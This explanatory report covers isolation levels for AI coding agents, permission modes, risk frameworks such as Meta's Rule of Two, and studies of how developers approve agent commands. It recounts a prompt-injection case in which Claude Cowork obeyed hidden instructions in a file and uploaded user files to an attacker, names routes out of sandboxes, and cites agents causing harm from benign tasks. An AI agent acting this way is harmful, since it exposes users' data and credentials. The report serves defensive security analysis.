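# Who decides how risky an AI agent's task is, and how that sets its isolation level

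## Isolation levels for AI agents and the moment one is chosen

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer by running commands, editing files and calling other tools. It reads each result and picks the next step. The model produces only text, so a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and enforces the limits the user has set. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime that supplies an agent's control logic, constraints and feedback. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work, and the code editors Cursor, Zed and VS Code each contain one.

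Because an agent acts, a mistake or an attack can lead it to delete files or send them to a stranger, not just give a bad answer. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find that much of the research on this problem shares the idea that agents become safer when something firmer than instructions to the model enforces their boundaries. The isolation level is the strength of one of these boundaries, which separates the agent's processes from the machine, its files, its credentials and the network. There may be no boundary at all, or the agent may run on a separate computer in a data centre. Stronger isolation tends to mean more set-up work, slower performance or tools that stop working, so Anthropic, in *Securely deploying AI agents*, advises readers to match the level to their situation. A developer on a laptop needs less isolation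 than a company processing many customers' data.

### One request, many programs

Suppose a developer downloads a repository (a folder containing a project's code and its history), opens it and types "set up this project and run its tests". Before the agent does anything, the editor or harness may show a trust dialog, where the developer chooses whether the folder's contents may run code. In VS Code, refusing turns on a restricted mode that also disables agents, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

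If the developer accepts, the model reads the project's instructions and proposes a command such as `npm install`, which fetches the packages a JavaScript project depends on. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, which may allow or block it. If no rule decides, the developer sees a permission prompt. If the developer approves, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm downloads perhaps several hundred packages, some of which may include scripts that run during installation. The agent then proposes `npm test`. After the developer approves a second prompt, the test runner loads the project's own code together with the packages.

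The developer has answered two questions about two short lines of text, but dozens of programs may have run. Without isolation, they all run with the developer's permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from this problem, since it means a test script can read the developer's login keys as easily as the developer can. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't monitor or control what happens once a subprocess takes over. Rules about particular commands have the same limitation. Zed gives the example of a rule against `git`, which does little to stop a script that calls git itself.

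How often the prompt appears depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code can only read without asking. A second mode also allows file edits, and a third allows exploring a codebase before any change. A fourth, meant for scripts, refuses any action the user has not approved in advance. In Auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and `bypassPermissions` allows nearly everything without a prompt. Codex's approval policies cover a similar range, from asking before any command outside a trusted set, to asking only when a command needs to cross the sandbox boundary, to never asking.

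These modes determine whether an action may start, but they aren't isolation levels, which limit what the resulting process can access. A harness that requires approval for every command puts no limit on what a command can access once the developer approves it.

### The levels, from weakest to strongest

With no isolation, the only defences are the prompts and the model's judgement. This level adds no overhead and every tool works, but any program the agent starts can access everything the developer's account can.

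The next level, usually called a sandbox, uses controls that the operating system already has, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary directory, and their traffic passes through a proxy that admits approved domains. The operating system applies these limits to npm and to every process npm starts, which a permission rule cannot do. The sandbox slows commands very little, and commands that stay within its limits need no approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer permission prompts after the sandbox was introduced.

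The default sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor restrict writing much more than reading, so a command can generally read files elsewhere on the machine, including credentials, unless the user blocks those paths. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set events) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools) all run outside it. A separate package, the sandbox runtime, puts the entire harness inside the same kind of boundary. Either way, the confined processes share the machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), and a flaw in the kernel could let them out.

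Some ordinary tools also stop working inside the sandbox. The May 2026 text of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives the examples of watchman, which watches files for changes, and docker, which builds and runs containers. It suggests running docker outside the sandbox. A project whose tests start a database through docker would then lose its isolation at that step.

A container gives the agent's processes their own view of the filesystem, the process list and the network. Files that nobody has mounted into it are absent, which removes most of the risk that the agent will read something it shouldn't. Anthropic rates a container's strength as "setup dependent", and its hardened example has no network, no special system privileges, a read-only root filesystem, an ordinary user account, and caps on memory and the number of processes. Overhead is low, but somebody has to build an image with the project's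 compilers and tools. The container still shares the host's kernel, and anything inside the container is exposed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its sandbox off, a malicious project can steal whatever is inside, including Codex's own credentials.

gVisor puts a second, user-space kernel between the container and the real one. It intercepts the requests that programs make to the operating system and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to break gVisor before it gets much access to the host's kernel. The price varies enormously with the work. By Anthropic's figures pure computation loses almost nothing, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages writes thousands of small files, so the request in the example probably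 sits towards the expensive end.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor enforces the separation. Firecracker, a program built to run small virtual machines called "microVMs", boots one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Docker's microVM also restores the use of docker, which the operating-system sandbox took away, because it contains its own copy of the docker service. However, when Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, wholly inside a virtual machine, any start-up failure made the product unusable, and companies' security-monitoring software could not monitor activity inside it.

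Sources disagree on whether a virtual machine should rank above gVisor, as it does here. Anthropic gives both the same rating and notes that a virtual machine depends on the quality of the software that runs it. NVIDIA prefers full virtualization, calls gVisor's guarantees "potentially weaker", and considers the overhead of virtualization small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

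In the most isolated setup, the agent works on a separate remote machine, usually a virtual machine that the vendor runs. The agent cannot reach the developer's computer, and the developer has almost nothing to install. However, the agent loses access to the local environment. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that uncommitted changes, editor state and extension tools do not automatically carry over to a cloud session, and that the session can still affect any outside service it has access to.

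Codex's cloud version splits the work into two phases. The set-up phase has a network connection for downloading dependencies and access to any secrets the user has configured. The harness then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This is sensible protection against a misled agent, but it helps less against a hostile package, because the package's installation script would run during set-up, with access to both the network and the secrets.

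### What stays open at every level

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that, with every option it lists, an agent with outbound network access can leak whatever it can read, and an agent with a writable project folder can alter the code. Setting up a project usually requires both kinds of access, because it involves downloading packages into the folder. Stronger isolation between the agent and the machine does not reduce either risk.

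Claude Cowork ran code in a virtual machine and let traffic out only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needed to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The virtual machine was not breached, and the proxy correctly identified the address as approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry any key except the session's own, and its engineers now treat approving a domain as permitting everything a program can do there.

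By that standard, many default lists are permissive. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists the domains that sandboxed commands may contact by default, which include github.com and every address under googleapis.com as well as the package registries that an installation needs. Anthropic names github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data leak. If a proxy checks only the requested hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic, code inside the sandbox may also be able to disguise a connection to an unlisted host as one to a listed host.

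An agent that can write to a project folder can change the project's build files, and the developer will eventually run those files in an ordinary terminal, outside any sandbox. Zed, which ships its own sandbox, calls the list of such routes out of the sandbox "almost endless". Harnesses close the best-known ones. Codex keeps the `.git` directory and its own configuration folder read-only even where the agent may otherwise write, and Cursor protects a similar set of paths. A read-only copy of the project would close them all, but then nobody could install anything into it. An overlay, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone accepts them, is a workable compromise if that person reads the changes before accepting them.

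### How the tools present the choice

Claude Code's documentation has a table that matches goals to approaches. It recommends the built-in sandbox for reducing prompts in everyday work on one's own machine, and a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime for unattended work. Other rows cover standardizing a team's environment, working from a device with no local set-up, and native Windows, where the built-in sandbox does not run. No row addresses where the code came from. The companion table on permission modes does, pairing "unfamiliar code" with Manual mode and listing the isolation needed as "None". That pairing makes sense if reviewing each command amounts to reviewing what the command will run, which was plainly not the case in the npm example.

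OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex's three sandbox modes alongside its approval policies. In `read-only`, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands; `workspace-write` allows edits and routine commands inside the project; `danger-full-access` removes the limits. At launch, Codex recommends `workspace-write` if the folder is under version control and `read-only` otherwise. Version control is good evidence that a developer can undo the agent's edits, but not that the code is safe to run, since a newly cloned malicious repository is also under version control. In some set-ups, Codex may keep a folder at `read-only` until the user says that it is trusted, which leaves that judgment to the user.

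Products differ more in their default isolation levels than in the levels they offer. GitHub (2026) released sandboxes for its Copilot agent in public preview only in June, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that users turn the VS Code sandbox on or off for each session, unless an organization requires it. The defaults for local work in the second half of 2026 were as follows.

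| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands by default | Network inside the sandbox by default |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, from OpenAI | On | Off |
| Zed | On, since release 1.14 in August 2026 | Off; the agent can ask for access |
| Cursor, in its recommended mode | On for commands that can work within it | A built-in list of domains |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | Off | A question for each new domain |
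| Copilot in VS Code, from Microsoft | Off | Open |

On the Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code sessions now normally start in the permission mode called auto mode. A subscriber who changes no settings therefore has a model reviewing the agent's actions, but no person reviewing them and no operating-system boundary around the agent. Even a developer who turns on the sandbox may not get that boundary, because by default Claude Code runs commands unconfined if the sandbox cannot start, for instance when a required package is missing.

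The isolation level can still change after work begins. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may propose rerunning it outside. Depending on the mode, the developer decides, the reviewing model decides, or the command reruns without anyone being asked. A setting turns off reruns outside the sandbox altogether. Cursor sends such reruns to its own reviewing model. The level can therefore be chosen at no fewer than two points, before the task, when almost nobody has looked at the project, and during it, when a command has just failed and running it outside the sandbox is the quickest way to continue.

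At both moments, the guidance depends on someone having already judged how risky the task is. Microsoft reserves the level without prompts for "when you trust the workspace". OpenAI limits running Codex without its sandbox in a development container to "trusted repositories". Anthropic asks readers to choose the right isolation for their threat model, meaning their view of who might attack and how. This leaves open who should judge the risk before the first command runs, and from what evidence.

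## Working out what makes a task risky

To choose an isolation level, somebody has to work out what could go wrong with the task and how bad it would be. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, suggests asking what an agent can reach and change, which outcomes are irreversible, and which "low-trust inputs" can influence its plan. For a single coding task, the risk depends on whose code and text the agent will read or run, what secrets and systems it can reach, what it can change or send out, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

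Text from strangers can enter a project in many places. NVIDIA lists pull requests, git histories, replies from MCP servers, and files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules`, which hold standing instructions for the agent. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model reads. Code from strangers is a separate danger, because a malicious program does its damage when it runs, even if the model never read it.

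An agent's access depends mostly on the machine it runs on. Developers' machines commonly hold API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials, access tokens and SSH keys, and NVIDIA points out that sandboxed processes often inherit these even when the task doesn't need them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems. An attacker compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that was rated low-risk on its function alone, inherits all of the agent's access, and approves payments.

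OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" is a useful measure of what an agent can change or send. It is the most serious result the agent can cause before someone or something outside it has to approve the next step. In the npm example, it covers everything the test runner can do once the developer has approved `npm test`. Some of that is easy to reverse, since version control can restore an edited file in seconds. A stolen key can be revoked if somebody notices the theft, but the thief keeps whatever they have already obtained with it.

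Three of these four parts depend on the isolation level. A container with no credentials limits what the agent can reach, and so how much lasting damage it can do, but it doesn't change who wrote the code. So before choosing a level, the developer needs to find out where the code and text come from and what access the task requires.

### Why the wording of a task is a poor guide

A developer who types `npm test` to check a project can't tell from the command what it will run. According to Debian's *npm-run-script*, a manual page for npm, `npm test` uses a mechanism that runs "an arbitrary command" from a list inside the package, written by whoever wrote the project. npm's own documentation adds that an entry with "pre" or "post" in front of a script's name runs before or after that script, so a project with a `pretest` entry runs it before any test starts.

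"Install the packages" probably sounds riskier than "run the tests", and until recently it was the better-known danger. Since version 12, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm no longer runs the installation scripts of a project's dependencies unless the user allows them. That closes one route for malicious code but doesn't make running the tests any safer. In July, Microsoft (2026) analysed a compromise of several packages from AsyncAPI, which makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. The malicious code ran when a program imported an affected package, as a test suite does almost as soon as it starts, so blocking installation scripts did not stop it. One of the packages was also an indirect dependency of many other tools, so the attack could affect developers who had never heard of the package.

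Research on agents that operate a computer through its screen gives some idea of how often harmless instructions end in harm. For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks with entirely benign instructions, where the harm came from the surroundings or from carrying out the task. In one type of task, the agent is asked to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials. An agent running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the harmful thing in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. The rate fell substantially when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the malicious purpose. In systems where one model splits the job into subtasks for another, the rate with Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose to 92.7%, which Ding and colleagues attribute to subtasks revealing even less about the whole job. These percentages shouldn't be applied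 to Claude Code or Codex, because the study used late-2025 models and left out agents that work through code. The same mechanism probably affects coding agents, though, since they also receive short, innocent requests and hand out subtasks.

*SEAM* (2026) builds tasks in which the instruction and each screen are individually harmless. The harm becomes apparent only when the agent combines a fact about a person with a fact about an object, for instance to see that an item is hazardous for its recipient. Each task has a twin with the same workflow but one changed fact that makes the action safe. Someone who saw only the request would have almost no way to tell which task in the pair is harmful.

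### Counting properties instead of estimating a risk

If the wording is uninformative and the attacker's plans are unknown, one option is to check whether the set-up would let an attack succeed, rather than estimate how likely an attack is. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the best-known version of this check in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in material that a stranger may have written, and can send information to the outside. Willison argues that models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's, so an attacker can plant an instruction to fetch the data and send it away. The theft can't be completed if any of the three conditions is missing.

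The trifecta covers theft and nothing else. An injected instruction to delete a database or add a back door to the source code needs no private data and no outgoing message. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to deal with this. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
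- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C to browse the internet, then permanently loses outside communication before it gains access to internal systems.

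Meta took the idea partly from a rule for programmers in the *Security* pages of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. The rule lets code have at most two of three properties: being written in a memory-unsafe language, processing untrustworthy inputs, and running without a sandbox. Code with the first two must therefore run in a sandbox, so the rule directly decides isolation. Meta's version takes one more step to reach that decision, because isolation is a way of removing B or C.

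Both AI rules are useful because someone can apply them from the configuration, without guessing at anyone's intentions. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because its wider third property covers harms other than data theft, and pointed to a study in which persistent attackers got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. But Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", since an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then relabelled the overlaps "lower risk". The reply repairs the rule, but someone now has to decide which systems count as sensitive. For a coding agent, the project folder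 is often one of them, and the agent can't do its job at an isolation level that removes access to it.

The larger gap for isolation is that both rules are about text that reaches the model, not code the agent runs. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent with B and C, which satisfies the rule by filtering the sources that enter its context window (the text the model has in front of it) by author. But a hostile package that the agent installs and runs may never enter the context window, and it can do everything the agent's processes can do without an injected instruction. To be useful for isolation, property A has to include code the agent will run as well as text it will read. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. An agent can wipe the wrong directory without any untrusted input.

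Counting also treats all secrets as equal and all strangers as equally suspect. If the rule is read strictly, most coding tasks on an ordinary laptop have all three properties, so it puts nearly everything in the top category and doesn't help people decide where to focus their effort.

### The break-even probability

A cost comparison puts the sizes back in. Let $p$ be the probability that the task brings an attack, $L_0$ the loss if that happens without isolation, $L_1$ the smaller loss with isolation, and $C$ the cost of isolating, mainly the developer's time. Without isolation the expected loss is $pL_0$. With isolation the developer pays $C$ for certain and still expects to lose $pL_1$. Isolation is the cheaper choice when

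$$p > \frac{C}{L_0 - L_1}$$

Stronger isolation is therefore worth its cost when the probability of an attack is greater than the cost of isolating the task divided by the loss that isolation avoids. Suppose isolating a task takes 15 dollars' worth of time and cuts the loss in an attack from 50,000 dollars to 5,000. Isolation then avoids a loss of 45,000 dollars, so it is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is above 15 divided by 45,000, or 1 in 3,000.

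It seems very unlikely that anyone can tell by inspection whether a project is above or below that line. An estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 justifies isolation, but one of 1 in 10,000 doesn't. To move from the lower figure to the higher one, a developer would have to find a feature that they know is about ten times as common in malicious projects as in harmless ones. Experience teaches this too slowly to be useful. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a developer still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without an attack. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 90%. So a clean record over 1,000 tasks, which might be a year's work, is only weak evidence for the lower rate, even assuming the developer would have noticed an attack.

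The formula is still useful because its other terms are easier to estimate and change. If a sandbox is already running and costs one dollar of extra time per task, the break-even probability drops to 1 in 45,000, so many more tasks are worth isolating even if nobody gets better at judging their risk. If isolation takes half a day to set up and costs 150 dollars, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 300.

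The calculation also helps a developer who can't decide between two probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, isolation would save 45 dollars on average and cost 15, so skipping it wastes 30 dollars. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, isolating wastes 10.50 dollars on average. A developer who finds the two equally plausible should isolate, because their average is about 1 in 1,800, and at that probability isolation still saves more than it costs.

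The loss figure is also a guess, and developers will tend to set it too low because part of the loss falls on other people. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that npm attackers have recently prioritized stealing developers' publishing tokens and using them to infect more packages. A developer whose token is stolen may lose an afternoon replacing keys, while people who install the infected packages lose much more.

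### Three tasks judged both ways

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a typo in their own project, on a laptop with the usual credentials. If the agent opens only one file, which the developer wrote, and changes one word, it has properties B and C but not A, so it passes Meta's rule. If we assume the chance of an attack is 1 in a million, the formula shows that isolation would avoid an expected loss of 4.5 cents. That doesn't justify spending $15 worth of someone's time to set it up, though there is no reason to switch off a sandbox that is already on.

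The number of properties can change easily, however. The agent may search the whole folder for the misspelled word and read text from installed packages, or it may run the tests to confirm that nothing broke. Strictly, the task then has all three properties, and Meta's rule requires supervision for a one-letter change. The formula's result barely changes, because the developer has probably run the same packages many times already and running them once more through an agent adds little risk. Even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, the avoided loss is 45 cents.

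Suppose a recruiter sends the same developer a coding test, a repository with instructions to get the program running and add a feature. The laptop is the same, so the possible loss and the break-even figure of 1 in 3,000 are the same as for the typo. But the probability of an attack is higher, because the sender picked both the code and the person who would run it, and an attacker posing as a recruiter would send exactly this request. If 1 in 100 such tests is hostile, isolation costs 15 dollars and avoids an expected loss of 450 dollars. To justify skipping it, the developer would have to trust a stranger enough to believe that fewer than 1 in 3,000 such tests are hostile.

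Counting the properties gives the same result, since all three are present, and also shows which one to remove. The test needs nothing from the developer's files, so B can be dropped, which makes this an easy case for isolation. On a fresh virtual machine or a remote one, with no personal credentials, a hostile program would find little besides the agent's own login and the half-finished test. The remaining loss is then likely to be well under 5,000 dollars.

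Updating dependencies on a machine that holds production credentials (the keys to a company's live systems) is a harder case, though it sounds routine. The task has all three properties: the agent brings in new code from many publishers, that code runs near the credentials, and there is a network connection. Suppose a successful attack costs $1,000,000, isolation cuts this to $100,000, and the extra work costs $60. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of a successful attack is above the break-even point of 1 in 15,000, which is a fifth of the threshold for the typo.

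A familiar publisher's name is weak evidence that a package is safe. Unit 42 describes an attack on June 1, 2026 that bypassed code review and compromised at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. Waiting to install a new release helps somewhat, because it gives others time to spot malicious code. Since July, GitHub's update service Dependabot has by default held back ordinary version updates until a release is three days old, while security fixes still go through immediately. The delay makes an attack less likely, but the credentials are just as exposed if one gets through.

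Doing the update on a machine without the production credentials removes B and satisfies Meta's rule. But the new code will later run in the product with those same credentials. The AsyncAPI compromise affected production services that imported the bad versions as well as developers' workstations. Unless somebody checks the new versions before they are deployed, isolating the update protects the developer's machine but only delays the danger to the live service. If isolation still leaves a loss of 900,000 dollars, it avoids only 100,000, and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 1,700. The 60 dollars might then be better spent on checking the new versions.

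## Leaving the judgement to the developer

Counting a task's properties and comparing its costs both require facts such as who wrote the code, which keys are on the machine and how bad a theft would be. Most harnesses leave the developer to supply them. Researchers have studied how developers answer permission prompts for single actions far more than how they choose an isolation level, so most of the evidence bears on isolation only indirectly, by showing how well developers notice danger and what they do about it.

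### One dangerous command per person

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its action reviewer, the second model that auto mode uses, on the same commands.

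The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that only the reviewer blocked 800 and only the testers blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

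If either people or the reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. At their overall rate, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Those commands were probably harder for people to catch as well.

The results also show approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more permission prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

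Fatigue within the session explains little of the failure, however. If the testers had kept up their early blocking rate of 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Showing fewer prompts would help a bit, but most people approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts before it. Some may have already formed the habit over months of clicking through prompts elsewhere, which an experiment on single sessions can't measure.

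There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% catch rate directly to developers at work. The testers had no code or credentials of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real harm. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post announcing that product as the new default. The experiment also compares only catch rates. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need to count how often people and the reviewer block harmless commands. Still, the gap between people and the reviewer is too large for these problems to explain. Developers who caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate would still approve more than half of them.

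### Approvals in ordinary sessions

Anthropic's usage data come from real work, but they are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in the year. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone can't prove it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect judge would approve 99.9% of prompts. The 97% looks bad mainly because of the experiment, which shows what people do when a command really is dangerous.

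Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses nearly all prompts, and 62% of users have ever used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% with a rule that allows any command and another 43% with a rule for an interpreter such as `python` or `node`. Interpreter rules allow nearly as much as a rule for any command, because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given.

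A developer who gets tired of prompts while working on their own code may write a rule to stop them, and that rule will still apply days later when the agent opens a stranger's repository.

Developers describe themselves as more cautious than this. In a survey of 1,100 people for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block unapproved system changes. The survey and the logs don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different users and tools, and a developer can give one permanent approval without letting the agent run entirely on autopilot. But a developer who has permanently approved `python` commands may sincerely believe that they approve the agent's actions, even though the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything and run it without asking.

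*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to decide. A few reports fall into both groups. The study covers only reports of damage, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

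### What the prompt leaves out

If most people approve a dangerous command even early in a session, the prompt may be part of the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. One of the file-damage reports involved a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains, as with `npm test`.

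Better prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four interfaces, to approve or deny 12 agent actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set at the start. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices.

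| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

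Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the range of plausible effects includes zero. Answering 50 prompts at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour, which few developers are likely to spend on a routine session.

People without any software background can also do much better than Anthropic's testers did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Each prompt described the action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Only 21% of this group let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it call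 the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user hadn't requested but might well welcome.

Participants should have refused seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' study, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. A developer may go weeks without meeting an action that should be refused, so these results don't show that clearer wording alone could lift developers from 14% to 60%.

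Running unfamiliar code poses a more basic difficulty, because nobody has a record of what a stranger's test script will do before it runs. The best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study worked because a monitor had recorded where each file came from, so the interface could show what sending it would mean. Clearer prompts should therefore help most with actions whose effects are known in advance, such as sending a file or deleting a branch.

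### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Reviewing the code an agent writes is a well-established way for developers to check its work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers who review code carefully are also careful about the actions they approve. In a survey, they asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and connecting to the internet.

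Overall, 64% said they often approve at least one type of request without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the others, a difference well within chance. Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, less often skipped close review when approving requests to read secrets, use personal data, change production settings or run destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it is equally possible that cautious people like to inspect diffs.

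Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Their odds of doing so were about three times as high, and still 2.76 times as high after adjustment for how long and how often they had used agents. Heavy users may both hear more stories and approve actions faster in ways that the adjustment missed, or people may hear of incidents because their own approvals caused one. The result counts against relying on warnings and training to produce careful approvals, though it doesn't show that ignorance makes developers safer.

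These answers are self-reported, and the sample is far from random. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380, many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and that they didn't ask about rules that approve actions in advance.

### Autonomy depends on who is at the keyboard

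The same survey's autonomy ratings matter more for isolation. Respondents rated each of 11 development activities from 1, for supervising their agents closely, to 5, for letting them work independently. If developers fitted their supervision to the kind of work, most would roughly agree on a rating for planning and on a different one for testing. The average ratings do differ somewhat between activities. For testing, 53% of respondents gave a 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

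To see how much this matters, Wu and colleagues modelled the rating $y_{ij}$ that developer $i$ gives activity $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + d_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average rating, $d_i$ is how far developer $i$'s ratings tend to be above or below $\mu$ in every activity, $a_j$ is how far ratings of activity $j$ tend to be above or below $\mu$ for every developer, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings and differences between activities explained 2.1%, which leaves 70.3% unexplained.

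These shares can also be read as correlations. One developer's ratings for two different activities have a correlation of about 0.28, so a developer who gives the agent a lot of freedom in testing is somewhat likely to do the same in documentation. Two developers' ratings for the same activity have a correlation of about 0.02, so knowing how one treats testing barely helps predict how the other does.

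This complicates any scheme in which each developer sets the isolation level but is supposed to base it on the task. One developer would probably run a job in a container while a colleague ran the same job with no isolation. Harnesses may contribute to this, because many set permissions for a whole session or project, which gives developers few opportunities to vary them. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions.

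The result doesn't show that developers ignore risk, because part of the unexplained 70.3% may be sensible adjustments that an average over activities can't capture. The survey allowed only one rating for "testing", which covers both running one's own tests after fixing a typo and running a recruiter's code for the first time. A developer who isolates every stranger's project and nothing else would look inconsistent or indifferent in these data. It would be a fairer test to ask about the code's origin and the credentials involved, which affect the risk much more than the activity does.

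The survey gives little support to the idea that developers allow more autonomy when their mistakes would do less harm. The 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. The survey also found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it with other safeguards, as none of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant link. The usual argument for isolation is that an agent can be given more freedom inside a stronger boundary, but nothing in this survey suggests that developers do this unprompted.

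### What raises and lowers scrutiny

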